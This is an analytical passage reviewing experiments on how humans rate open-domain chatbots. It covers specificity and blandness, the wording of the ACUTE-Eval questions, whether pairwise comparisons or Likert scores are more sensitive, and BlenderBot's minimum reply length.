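GenericBot is an extreme case, and few developers would release anything like it. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) instead varied a neural chatbot's specificity by degrees. The chatbot tended to ask generic questions such as "What music do you like?" and give dull answers such as "I like all kinds of music."

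They measured specificity by how rare a reply's words are. If a collection has R replies and the word w appears in c of them, the word's inverse document frequency is

IDF(w) = log(R / c).

They then rescaled this so that the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1. Suppose there are 100,000 replies, the most common word appears in half of them, and the rarest appears in only one. A word that appears in 10,000 replies scores about 0.15, and a word that appears in 10 scores about 0.79. A reply's specificity is the average score of its words.

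One use of this measure was weighted decoding. When the chatbot chooses its next word, the program multiplies each candidate word's rarity score by a weight and adds the result to the logarithm of the word's probability. With a weight of 4, a word whose rarity score is 0.5 higher than another's gains 2 points on it, which is like making it about seven times as probable. A negative weight favours common words. The method needs no retraining, but it can make the chatbot choose words that make no sense. When a user wrote that he was studying law, a weight of −5 produced "Oh", and a weight of 7 produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

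As an alternative, See and colleagues used conditional training. They sorted the training replies into ten equal groups by average word rarity and trained the chatbot with each reply's group number as an extra input, so that they could request a group when the chatbot was in use. The resulting replies had a narrower range, from "Sounds like you are a great person!" for the most generic group to "That sounds like a rewarding career!" for one of the most specific, but were mostly well formed.

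Rarity is only a rough proxy for specificity because it does not depend on what the user wrote. "So you are a law student?" scored 18.3% for rarity, slightly below "That sounds like a lot of fun" at 18.4%, although only the law question relates to the user's message. A nonsensical reply about a philosophy test scored 38.5%.

Newer measures can have a similar weakness. *MemUse* (2026), a study of long-term conversations with an AI companion, measures specificity by the rate of proper nouns. By that measure, the question about the sewing machine's drive belt and the reply "That's great!" would both score zero.

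### Ratings after a conversation

See and colleagues tested 28 versions of their chatbot, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. A worker and the chatbot each played an assigned character and chatted for six turns. The worker then answered eight questions, mostly on scales from 1 to 4, including how enjoyable the chatbot was to talk to (engagingness), how interesting the conversation was, and whether the chatbot made sense. The researchers adjusted the scores for how strict or lenient each worker was.

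The baseline in the table below and the specific and generic versions all used the same control to stop the chatbot repeating itself. For comparison, human replies had an average word rarity of 0.212.

| Version | Word rarity | Engagingness | Interestingness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, −10 | 0.111 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.28 |
| Conditional training, most generic group | 0.148 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.61 |
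| Baseline | 0.177 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 |
| Weighted decoding, 4 | 0.212 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 |
| Conditional training, group 7 | 0.216 | 2.91 | 2.81 | 3.55 |
| Weighted decoding, 6 | 0.255 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.41 |
| Weighted decoding, 8 | 0.404 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.87 |

See and colleagues conclude that a good conversation balances generic and specific replies. When they used weighted decoding to control how specific the replies were, engagingness was highest at a weight of 4, where the chatbot's words were about as rare as a person's, and fell sharply at both extremes. More specific versions also made a little less sense.

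But the fall at the generic end seems to come from broken replies rather than bland ones. Weighted decoding at −10 often produced malformed text, as See and colleagues acknowledge. Conditional training produced a generic chatbot with well-formed replies, and the ratings did not penalise it for blandness. It scored 2.93 for engagingness, slightly above the baseline and about the same as the best specific version, and it at least matched the baseline on interestingness and making sense.

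The gain from moderate specificity is also less certain than See and colleagues suggest. They call the improvement in engagingness significant, but the unadjusted averages were 2.99 for a weight of 4 and 2.89 for the baseline. Individual scores had a standard deviation of almost 0.9, so with about 100 raters per version, the standard error of the difference is around 0.12, larger than the difference itself. Stopping the chatbot from repeating itself had a much clearer effect, raising adjusted engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82.

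The version rated most engaging, at 2.99, was no more specific than the baseline by word rarity, but it asked questions in about 66% of its replies, compared with the baseline's 50%. When another version asked a question in nearly every reply, only 11.9% of workers said it asked too many. A question like "What music do you like?" is as generic as "That's great!", but raters seem to have liked being asked. The task may have encouraged this, because both speakers were instructed to get to know each other.

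### The same conversations side by side

See and colleagues were surprised that the more specific versions did not score clearly higher for interestingness, so they showed new crowdworkers pairs of conversations from the same experiment, one with a more specific version and one with the baseline, and asked which speaker was more interesting. The results were very different from the original scores.

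| Version compared with the baseline | Change in interestingness score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, 6 | +0.09 | 84.1% |
| Weighted decoding, 4 | +0.10 | 75.5% |
| Conditional training, group 7 | −0.03 | 56.2% |

Side-by-side win rates of 75.5% and 84.1% would correspond to average gaps of about 0.8 and 1.2 points in interestingness scores, if those scores followed a bell curve with the spread See and colleagues found and raters picked the conversation they would have scored higher. The measured gaps, before adjustment, were 0.04 and 0.10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.24.

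See and colleagues suggest that interestingness is so subjective that scores are hard to compare across raters, a problem that side-by-side choices avoid. But random differences in raters' strictness make scores noisier without shrinking the average gap between two chatbots. Even if the true gap were at the top of its margin of error, strictness could explain the whole discrepancy between the two results only if roughly nine-tenths of the variation in scores came from the raters rather than the conversations. That share seems implausibly high, though strictness may explain part of the discrepancy.

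They also suspect that workers rated the task instead of the chatbot. The wording supports this, since workers used the scale to rate how interesting or boring "this conversation" was, and half of it was their own. In the side-by-side test, workers were asked about the speaker and told to disregard the other person. The task may also have limited how interesting any conversation could be, since conversations between two people scored only 2.92 for interestingness after adjustment, about the same as those with the more specific chatbots.

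The wording can't be the whole explanation either, because the engagingness question was about the other speaker and specificity had only a small effect there too. Workers also gave clearly lower interestingness scores to broken chatbots, so they weren't ignoring the chatbot when they rated the conversation. The scale seems to have been much better at detecting failures than interesting replies.

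The two evaluations also differed in ways that See and colleagues don't offer as explanations. One group scored conversations they had taken part in, while the other only read conversations and chose between them side by side. A reader may care more about new information than someone who is enjoying being asked about herself.

The researchers also filtered the side-by-side raters for quality with extra comparisons between human conversations and the baseline, which removed about 40% of the judgments. If they dropped workers who found the baseline more interesting than a person, the filter may have favoured workers who like specific replies, because the human replies also used rarer words.

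The experiment shows that people can prefer specific chatbots to generic ones by a wide margin even when their scores barely differ. It can't show that the pairwise format caused this, because the question, the rater's role and the selection of raters changed at the same time.

It also doesn't show that rarer words are enough to make a chatbot interesting. Weighted decoding (weight 4) and conditional training (group 7) had almost the same average word rarity, but won 75.5% and 56.2% of their comparisons with the baseline. One possible reason is that the conditionally trained version asked far fewer questions, in about 17% of its replies compared with 46% for weighted decoding. Its win over the baseline is also uncertain. With about 300 judgments, 56.2% is only just significant, and several people seem to have judged the same pairs, which would make the judgments less independent than the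 test assumes.

### Generic replies and slightly odd ones

See and colleagues also tried to make the chatbot's replies more closely related to the user's last message. They read 100 examples themselves and chose a setting that made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. However, crowdworkers rated this version a slightly worse listener than the version without the adjustment. The researchers conjecture that, compared with themselves, crowdworkers are less tolerant of slightly nonsensical replies and more tolerant of generic replies that have little to do with the message.

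The listening scores are weak evidence for this, because the gap between them after adjustment (3.13 and 3.21) was well within the uncertainty. The score for making sense fell more, from 3.70 to 3.41. So raters probably noticed the odd replies, but there is no good evidence that they noticed the better listening. The researchers also looked at examples, while the crowdworkers rated whole conversations. An occasional odd reply may matter more in a conversation, where it can make the user doubt everything else.

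Other results fit the conjecture better. Google's raters called GenericBot sensible more often than they did DialoGPT, and See and colleagues' well-formed generic chatbot was not rated lower for being generic. The side-by-side test is evidence against the conjecture, because the version with a weight of 6 won 84.1% of comparisons despite making less sense than the baseline. Perhaps raters' tolerance depends on the question, and they forgive odd replies when asked about interest but bland ones when asked about sense or enjoyment.

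### Similar experiments with newer chatbots

Current language models can usually write specific replies without help, so recent experiments tend to vary something else, most often whether the chatbot uses what it knows about the user. Personalisation overlaps only partly with specificity. If a user writes about a drive belt, a reply about the belt is specific to the message even if the chatbot remembers nothing about the user.

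*Tailored to you* (2026) compared two personalised chatbots with an ordinary one over several sessions. Participants' ratings of how appropriate and how competent the chatbots were differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. In the earlier result, ratings of interestingness also hardly changed between chatbots. The personalised replies in *Tailored to you* may have been no better than the ordinary ones, so the similar ratings don't show that participants overlooked a difference in quality.

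*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, compared a version that remembered data from the user's wearable device with one that didn't, and let participants comment in their own words. Participants found both versions usable, but those whose chatbot remembered the data praised tailored replies far more often. One person using the other version wished the chatbot could find patterns in past conversations. Both groups wanted it to remember more of their earlier conversations, so remembering the device's data was not a substitute. Comments like these can reveal a missing quality that a usability score doesn't measure, but they don't show how much it matters.

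The choice of question matters in side-by-side tests too. See and colleagues had asked which speaker was more interesting, a question that favours new information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, asked participants the broader question of which of two replies to the same query they would prefer to receive. Participants answered on a five-point scale that let them call the two about the same, and the instructions did not present personalisation as desirable.

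The same study tested how stable such choices are by having ten participants judge the same pairs again three days later. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one reply much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The figures are rough with so few people, but win rates based on slight preferences should probably be read with some caution.

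Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) also varied how a chatbot declines a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but no actionable detail cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The same replies might look vague next to a full answer, so their scores probably depend on what else raters have seen or expect.

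The closest recent equivalent to GenericBot is in *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026), which prompts a language model to write deliberately laconic and passive replies. It uses an automatic metric, rather than human raters, to find those that score furthest below ordinary replies for engagingness, then uses them as examples of what a chatbot should avoid. This assumes that the metric marks down bland replies for the same reasons people would, but See and colleagues' ratings give some reason to doubt that people mark them down at all.

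Blandness may also be harder to isolate in modern chatbots, because a reply can include plenty of details and still follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,265 empathic replies from six language models. Between 83% and 90% of them matched a single template, a sequence of moves such as validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. Human replies were more varied. The researchers suggest that the template explains why people rate such replies as more empathic than those written by humans, but they did not vary it to test this. An experiment could do so by keeping the details of each reply the same and changing only whether it follows the template.

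## ACUTE-Eval and the wording of the engagingness question

When See and colleagues had raters compare conversations side by side, the raters preferred chatbots that gave more specific replies, a preference that had barely appeared in the original scores. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) turned this kind of test into a general protocol and chose its questions by experiment. They also ran it on the same conversations from three of these chatbots, which helps to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the format.

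### How a comparison works

Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots, or reuse old ones. A crowdworker who took no part in them then sees two conversations on one screen, one from each chatbot. The chatbots' lines are in colour and their partners' lines are in grey, because a witty or dull partner shouldn't affect the verdict. The worker answers a single question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", by picking Speaker 1 or Speaker 2, with no option for a tie. Workers are encouraged to give a short reason, and the researchers exclude anyone who never does.

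Each worker judges only a few pairs, since Li and colleagues found in early trials that results replicated better when no one person had much influence. The first pair is a control that compares a conversation between two people with a conversation with a weak chatbot. If a worker prefers the chatbot, the researchers discard all of her answers. This removes careless workers, but also any who sincerely preferred the chatbot.

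Finally, a binomial test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if every vote were a coin toss. With 100 votes, the split must be at least 61–39 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Thirteen wordings

To choose the questions, Li and colleagues picked one pair of conversations by hand for each of two chat tasks. In both pairs, one speaker was a person and the other was a weak chatbot. They then collected about 20 judgments for each of 13 wordings and kept the ones on which workers agreed most. These are the results for engagingness and interestingness:

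| Quality | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Engagingness | Which speaker do you think is more captivating? | 84.2% |
| Engagingness | Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| Interestingness | Who is more interesting, if you had to call one speaker interesting and one boring? (paraphrased) | 86.7% |
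| Interestingness | Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| Interestingness | Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| Interestingness | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |

Agreement ranged from 71.4% to 76.9% for the three questions about which speaker seemed human, and from 85% to 100% for the three about knowledge.

Li and colleagues conclude that phrasing is important, but 20 judgments are too few to show much. One vote is worth five percentage points, and the winning engagingness question beat the runner-up by less than that. Even the 17-point gap between the best and worst interestingness questions is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The "boring" question may also have done badly because it asks workers to pick the worse speaker, so a worker who skims it and clicks on the speaker she likes gives the wrong answer.

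The choice of weak chatbots is a larger problem for detecting blandness. Both were highly repetitive, and crowdworkers were already known to dislike repetition, so the experiment selected questions that make people agree in rejecting a repetitive chatbot. "Which speaker repeats themselves less?" might have produced close to 100% agreement, but it would fail to detect a chatbot that is dull in a new way each turn. If the weak chatbots had been bland but well-formed, workers could have disagreed on all 13 questions, or agreed most on a different one.

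Agreement between workers doesn't show that a question measures what the researcher has in mind. Workers could agree perfectly because they all pick the speaker who writes more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee the intended interpretation. They argue only that it makes a uniform interpretation more likely, and that researchers still have to word their questions carefully. They also tested the chosen questions on engagingness, interestingness and humanness with the same chatbot on both sides, and the votes split close to 50–50. This test is useful for detecting a bias towards one side of the screen, but it can't detect a question that measures the wrong quality.

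Reliability is generally easier to demonstrate than validity. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), a repeat of the evaluation correlated with the original at 0.969, which shows that the method gives stable results but not what those results measure. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) complained that little work had assessed the validity of methods for evaluating open-domain chatbots.

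### "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?"

The main alternative at the time came from ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition. Paid workers and chatbots played assigned characters and got to know each other over four to six turns (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*). Each worker then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. See and colleagues reused the question with the answers "Not at all", "A little", "Somewhat" and "A lot".

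Besides the difference in format, the enjoyment question is about a conversation that has already happened, while the ACUTE-Eval question is about a longer one that the rater has to imagine. A rater might enjoy being asked about her hobbies for six turns but not want sixty turns of it. The ACUTE-Eval wording could therefore penalise bland chatbots more, but the experiment can't confirm this because its 13 wordings didn't include the enjoyment question.

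Chatbots that generated their own text got slightly higher enjoyment scores than those that retrieved existing replies, although retrieval sometimes produced more interesting lines. Dinan and colleagues suggest that generic replies may have scored higher because they were "safe".

The six finalists' scores offer only mixed support. The table shows the share of each chatbot's words that were rare (appearing fewer than 100 times in the training data) and the share of its replies that were unique across all its conversations.

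| Speaker | Enjoyment | Rare words | Unique replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.48 | 4.8% | 99% |
| Lost in Conversation | 3.11 | 2.2% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 2.68 | 2.5% | 97% |
| Little Baby | 2.44 | 4.9% | 91% |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 2.33 | 1.3% | 83% |
| Happy Minions | 1.92 | 0.3% | 53% |
| ADAPT Centre | 1.60 | 1.7% | 98% |

The winner, Lost in Conversation, reused replies much more than Hugging Face did. Dinan and colleagues think this probably didn't affect its score because the conversations were so short, though they warn that users of a real product might tire of the repetition. Little Baby used rare words as often as people did but came third. Happy Minions looks like the blandest finalist on both measures and scored poorly, but it beat ADAPT Centre, which almost never reused a whole reply. The chatbots differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of blandness from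 six scores. ADAPT Centre, for example, repeated pairs of words within its conversations over four times as often as people did.

Question-asking may have mattered more. In its 100 conversations, the Hugging Face chatbot began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Two researchers scored a sample of conversations without knowing which chatbot was which, and complained that the Hugging Face one asked too many questions. See and colleagues, however, found that a chatbot with questions in 66% of its replies was the most engaging. These findings may be compatible, because questions can be welcome if they follow from what the user wrote, while Dinan and colleagues think that unrelated ones make a conversation feel disjointed.

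### The same chatbots under both questions

See and colleagues' question-asking chatbot had a slightly higher engagingness score than their more specific one, 3.07 against 2.99 before adjustment. In ACUTE-Eval, the order was reversed, and the specific chatbot won 59% of the comparisons. (Li and colleagues call it "Interesting"; their score differences match those of the version with a weight of 4.)

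The evidence is too weak to conclude that people enjoy being asked questions but would choose the more specific speaker for a long conversation. The 0.08-point gap in scores is smaller than its standard error of about 0.12. The 59% win probably wasn't significant either, because a win of that size needs about 130 votes. Of the nine pairs of speakers that already had comparable engagingness scores, only three reached significance in ACUTE-Eval, and at least three had wider margins than 59%.

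The difference between the two methods is clearer in other pairs. If individual enjoyment scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9, as in See and colleagues' study, each gap in average scores would imply a particular win rate.

| Pair | Gap in enjoyment score | Implied win rate | ACUTE-Eval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific over baseline | 0.10 | 53% | 66% |
| Question-asking over baseline | 0.18 | 56% | 58% |
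| Specific over question-asking | −0.08 | 47% | 59% |
| Lost in Conversation over Hugging Face | 0.43 | 63% | 54% |
| Lost in Conversation over ConvAI2's baseline | 0.67 | 70% | 57% |

The comparisons favoured the specific chatbot more than its scores would predict, but they separated the competition entries less. So ACUTE-Eval doesn't seem to be just a more sensitive version of the same measurement. People who take part in a conversation may be more bothered by a partner who asks too many questions or loses track of what was said, while readers notice how much information each speaker offers. However, the two researchers who scored the competition's conversations were also readers, and both clearly preferred Lost in Conversation to Hugging Face. Each row of the table is also too uncertain to prove much on its own.

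The specific chatbot's advantage has the best support, because it beat the baseline on every question. It won 66% of comparisons on engagingness, 71% on interestingness and 64% on which speaker sounded more human. The gaps in average scores on the same qualities were 0.10, 0.04 and −0.01. It had also won 75.5% of comparisons in See and colleagues' own side-by-side test, which worded the interestingness question differently. The choice of question is therefore less likely to explain why the comparisons showed a preference that the scores didn't. The rater's role and the filtering of raters remain possible explanations, since ACUTE-Eval also used onlookers as raters and a control pair to filter them.

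Li and colleagues did not include See and colleagues' well-formed generic chatbot, which had scored slightly above the baseline for engagingness. Including it would have been the most direct test of whether comparisons penalise blandness where enjoyment scores don't.

### Chatbots that talk to themselves

Conversations between chatbots and people are slow and expensive to collect, so Li and colleagues also had raters compare self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to itself. Most of the chatbots ranked in the same order as when they had talked to people.

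The Hugging Face chatbot was an exception. Its conversations with itself quickly broke down into unnatural text, although its conversations with people didn't. When raters compared self-chats, they preferred the older ConvAI2 baseline 74% of the time. In conversations with people, Hugging Face had beaten that baseline on enjoyment scores and in 55% of ACUTE-Eval comparisons. Li and colleagues therefore recommend self-chat for early experiments but advise care in drawing conclusions from it.

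Self-chat may also exaggerate blandness, because a dull chatbot talking to itself has no human partner to bring up their own news and keep the conversation going. Consistent with this, See and colleagues' rather generic baseline lost to the specific chatbot 73% of the time in self-chat, compared with 66% when both chatbots talked with people. It also lost more often to the question-asking chatbot, 67% of the time in self-chat compared with 58%.

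In self-chat, the specific chatbot beat the question-asking one 63% of the time. All nine pairs with earlier scores differed significantly in this version, and this pair was presumably one of them. But a chatbot that asks a question in most of its replies converses awkwardly with itself, because it tends to respond to each question with another. Its self-chats also opened with nearly the same lines every time: "Hello, how are you doing today?" and "I am doing well, how about yourself?" A rater who saw only one or two of these conversations would have had little chance to notice the repetition.

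### Sensitivity and dullness

Li and colleagues present ACUTE-Eval as more sensitive than Likert scores, meaning that it finds a statistically significant difference more often. The table counts the significant results among pairs evaluated with both methods. PersonaChat is the character-playing task from ConvAI2, and in Wizard of Wikipedia one speaker discusses a topic with help from Wikipedia.

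| Task and question | Pairs | Likert scores | ACUTE-Eval, human partners | ACUTE-Eval, self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat, engagingness | 9 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| PersonaChat, interestingness | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| PersonaChat, humanness | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |

With human partners, ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in 17 of 25 pairs, slightly more than the 15 found with Likert scores, but it did worse than Likert scores on engagingness in PersonaChat. The perfect result for self-chat is less impressive than it looks, because it includes a significant win for the ConvAI2 baseline over Hugging Face that contradicts every result with human partners. Self-chat may therefore be very sensitive to differences that users would never encounter.

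Likert scores also showed a difference that did not appear in the comparisons. In Wizard of Wikipedia, people scored 1.2 points higher for engagingness than a chatbot that retrieved replies without access to the encyclopedia. In ACUTE-Eval, that chatbot won 52% of its comparisons with people. Perhaps its retrieved replies read well to someone outside the conversation but were less satisfying to the person talking to it.

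A test's sensitivity matters for detecting dullness because a dull reply is less noticeable than a broken one. Suppose a developer replaces a chatbot's occasional odd replies with bland ones. Scores may rise noticeably because the odd replies were glaring. If the change also makes each conversation slightly less interesting, a test that can't detect small differences will pick up the improvement but miss the loss.

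Small differences take a lot of data to detect. If raters truly prefer one chatbot 66% of the time, about 75 votes give an 80% chance of a significant result. If they prefer it 55% of the time, that rises to about 780 votes. Detecting a true gap of 0.10 points in enjoyment scores with the same probability would take roughly 1,200 ratings of each chatbot, but these studies usually collected about 100. When Li and colleagues compared the methods on the specific chatbot and the baseline, the difference was significant with both versions of ACUTE-Eval but not with Likert scores.

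Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, make a similar complaint about the number of comparisons that chatbot studies need. They use a statistical model from educational testing, where it estimates the quality of the questions as well as the ability of the students. In a chatbot study, the model can identify which prompts are useful for telling systems apart. This might help with blandness, since a prompt like "See you tomorrow!" gives a chatbot that writes specific replies little chance to do better than one that writes generic replies.

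People still struggle to detect small differences between conversations with newer systems. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose between whole conversations that a language model had already scored for empathy. When the scores differed by one point, they picked the higher-scored conversation only 51% of the time. The rankings from all their choices still correlated at 0.85 with the language model's, so individual choices can be close to random and still produce a useful ranking when combined. The one-point differences may also have been scoring errors by the language model rather than real differences in empathy.

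### Engagingness in later studies

Researchers have continued to give the same name to different questions. Chen's (2021) survey, *Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Chatbots*, lists studies that measured engagingness by past enjoyment, by willingness to have a long conversation, and by whether a single reply made the rater want to continue. One study labelled "overall" almost the same question that another called "engaging". A bland reply could score well on past enjoyment but badly on making the rater want to continue, so a high engagingness score means little without the wording of the question.

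*Advancing Multi-Party Dialogue Framework with Speaker-ware Contrastive Learning* (2025) had people judge engagement alongside relevance, coherence and whether a reply suited the speaker. Instead of asking about engagement, *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) had judges compare systems on specificity, interestingness, sensibleness and how naturally the conversation changed topic. Separate questions should show when a chatbot is sensible but dull. This study found no such trade-off, because human judges preferred the researchers' system on all four qualities. The system won over 70% of the human comparisons overall, but only about 40% of those judged by a language model, many of which were ties. Replacing human raters with a language model may therefore make comparisons less sensitive.

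Another weakness of asking raters whom they would prefer for "a long conversation" is that they usually see a short one. A rater who has read six turns has to guess whether the speaker would still be enjoyable to talk to after thirty. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that language models' replies got worse over a long dialogue, and that people consistently preferred human-written replies.

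## Experiments that apply several rating methods to the same chatbots

In both See and colleagues' experiment and the ACUTE-Eval study, the format of the judgment and the rater's role changed at the same time. Smith and colleagues came closer to isolating the format. They evaluated the same four chatbots under five protocols with closely matched questions. If a worker's messages in the chat tasks failed their quality checks, they dropped that worker's answers from every protocol.

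### Five protocols for four versions of BlenderBot

All four chatbots were versions of BlenderBot, which Facebook's AI researchers released in 2020. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and couldn't end a reply until it had written 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other three each differed from it in one main way. One had no minimum reply length, one was about thirty times smaller, and one was trained only on Reddit discussions, while the others were then trained further on purpose-built dialogues.

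Two of the protocols involved a single chatbot. A worker chatted with it for six turns, marked each reply for whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and then scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on the same three qualities. In the third protocol, the worker chose between two chatbots' drafts at every turn. The last two followed the ACUTE-Eval procedure; one used conversations between chatbots and people, and the other used self-chats.

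To compare the methods, Smith and colleagues converted all the results into win rates. For the single-chatbot protocols, they repeatedly drew ratings of each chatbot at random and counted how often one chatbot scored higher than the other. For the turn-by-turn choices, they counted the chatbot that won most of turns 2 to 6 as the winner of the conversation. They left out the first turn of these choices and the first two turns of the single-chatbot ratings because this separated the chatbots more clearly.

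### Replies with and without a minimum length

The comparison between the main version and the one without a minimum length is the most relevant to blandness. The table shows how often the main version won with its longer replies.

| Method | Rater | Preference | Humanness | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations with people, side by side | Onlooker | 77% | 77% | 85% |
| Whole self-chats, side by side | Onlooker | 82% | 83% | 73% |
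| Drafts side by side, most of turns 2–6 won | Participant | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Drafts side by side, share of all turns won | Participant | 63% | 63% | 68% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, converted | Participant | 58% | 59% | 65% |
| Marks on each reply, converted | Participant | 55% | 52% | 60% |

Participants made both the turn-by-turn choices and the single-chatbot judgments, so the rater's role can't explain why the two methods gave such different results.

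The difference also shows up in judgments of single replies. Workers marked 70% of the main version's replies as engaging, and 71% of the shorter-replying version's. If they had chosen between two drafts based on these marks, the main version would have won about half the time, but it won 63% of the actual choices. Workers marked 44% of the main version's replies as interesting, compared with 35% of the other version's. Those rates imply a win rate of about 59%, excluding ties, but the main version won 68% of direct choices.

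One likely reason is that a yes-or-no mark can't record degrees. If each chatbot's replies pass 70% of the time, both replies would pass in about half of all pairs. The marks treat these pairs as ties, but a worker who has to choose can still pick the reply that offers more. Fewer replies earned the mark for interest, so that mark could show a larger difference between the chatbots. Scores from 1 to 5 are partly limited in the same way near the top of the scale, where the main version averaged 4.19 for preference and the version with shorter replies averaged 4.02.

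The quiz that workers had to pass before making turn-by-turn comparisons may also have influenced their choices. It showed four pairs of replies, each with one reply that was meant to be clearly better. One pair set "Ok. Cool" against a longer reply that begins "That sounds good, hopefully you get that sorted out". The short reply was presumably the wrong answer, and learning this might have made workers more likely to pick long replies. The quiz can't explain the whole-conversation results, though, because only the turn-by-turn protocol included it.

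Smith and colleagues suggest that comparing whole conversations makes differences in length especially visible. Such comparisons may also add up many small preferences. Over turns 2 to 6, workers picked the main version's draft 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the question. If each turn were an independent vote, the main version would win at least three of the five turns in about 80% to 84% of conversations. The actual figures were close to this, both in the turn-by-turn protocol and when onlookers compared whole conversations. So the high win rates for whole conversations could arise even if onlookers noticed only what was already visible in single replies.

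The preference for longer replies didn't extend to the opening turn. When the message was "Hi!", workers preferred the main version's draft 40% of the time, although 59% found it more interesting. With about 40 conversations per question, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. Still, a generic reply suits a brief greeting, and a protocol that counted only first replies would have missed the main version's advantage on preference.

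Smith and colleagues also found that marks for later turns predicted a worker's final score better than marks for earlier turns. They suspect that workers remember the end of a conversation best. If so, final scores penalise a chatbot that becomes dull towards the end more than one that starts dull and improves.

### Longer replies and more specific ones

A longer reply isn't necessarily more specific. The fuller reply in the quiz would suit almost anyone with an unfinished task, so a chatbot could win these comparisons by padding its generic replies.

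Smith and colleagues listed the 20 most characteristic words in workers' written reasons for choosing each version. The main version's list includes "information", "detailed", "engaging" and "longer", while the shorter-replying version's includes "simple", "short", "direct" and "precise". Many workers seem to have believed that they were choosing based on content, and some seem to have wanted brevity. But "information" also appears in the lists for the other two comparisons, once as a reason for choosing the chatbot that had learned only from Reddit, so it may be as much a stock compliment as a reaction to longer replies.

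The original BlenderBot paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), provides better evidence. Roller and colleagues introduced the minimum length partly to make replies less dull. The program blocks the token that ends a reply until the reply is long enough. They tested several minimums on self-chats by asking raters whom they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation, with about 140 judgments per minimum. The chatbot beat the same chatbot with no minimum in 52% of comparisons when the minimum was 5 tokens, 68% at 10 tokens, 83% at 20 and 82% at 40. Roller and colleagues warn that overlong replies make a chatbot seem to waffle, but these tests show no penalty for minimums of up to 40 tokens.

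They then had people chat with several versions of BlenderBot and compared these chats with published conversations with Google's Meena and with conversations between people. The last two versions in the table keep the 20-token minimum. One had extra training that penalised phrases it used more often than people do, and the other could look up facts in Wikipedia.

| Version | Beat Meena on engagingness | Beat Meena on humanness | Beat people on engagingness |
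|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| 20-token minimum | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Fewer stock phrases | 64% | 70% | 48% |
| Wikipedia facts | 61% | 59% | 47% |

The minimum length made the biggest difference, but it also made the chatbot overuse stock phrases. In 100 conversations, the version with the 20-token minimum used "lot of fun" 39 times and "Do you have" 110 times. In the same number of human messages, these phrases appeared 0 and 6 times. The extra training cut the chatbot's counts to 18 and 60, but its engagingness ratings did not improve against either Meena or people. When raters compared the two versions' self-chats directly, the one with fewer stock phrases won 54% of 165 judgments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

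These results suggest that the engagingness question rewards length much more reliably than it penalises formulaic wording. Roller and colleagues attribute this to raters judging short conversations separately, so nobody reads enough of them to notice a recurring phrase. They also tried conversations twice as long and found no significant drop in quality in the second half. But raters saw only that half, so they couldn't notice any repetition of the first.

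Access to Wikipedia did not help the chatbot, which is another reason to be cautious about the word "information" in workers' explanations. Roller and colleagues think that chats starting with "Hi!" rarely call for much knowledge, and that the chatbot sometimes used facts wrongly or where it didn't need them. The comparison therefore isn't a clean test of whether raters like informative replies.

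People also wrote longer messages to the version with a minimum length, averaging 16.3 tokens per message, compared with 11.3 for the version without one. Roller and colleagues take longer messages as a sign of interest. But an onlooker who compares the conversations also sees a livelier human partner in one of them, and may give the chatbot credit for it despite instructions to ignore the partner.

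The minimum length roughly doubled BlenderBot's average reply, from 9.5 to 21.3 tokens. People in the comparison conversations averaged 18.0 tokens, so raters may have been rejecting replies that were unusually short for a chat. Their choices don't show that they would prefer replies much longer than these.

### Replies that make little sense

The methods ranked in a different order when Smith and colleagues compared the main version with the version trained only on Reddit, whose replies often made less sense in context.

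| Method | Preference | Humanness | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts side by side, most of turns 2–6 won | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| Scores from 1 to 5, converted | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Whole conversations with people, side by side | 70% | 54% | 59% |
| Marks on each reply, converted | 64% | 62% | 60% |

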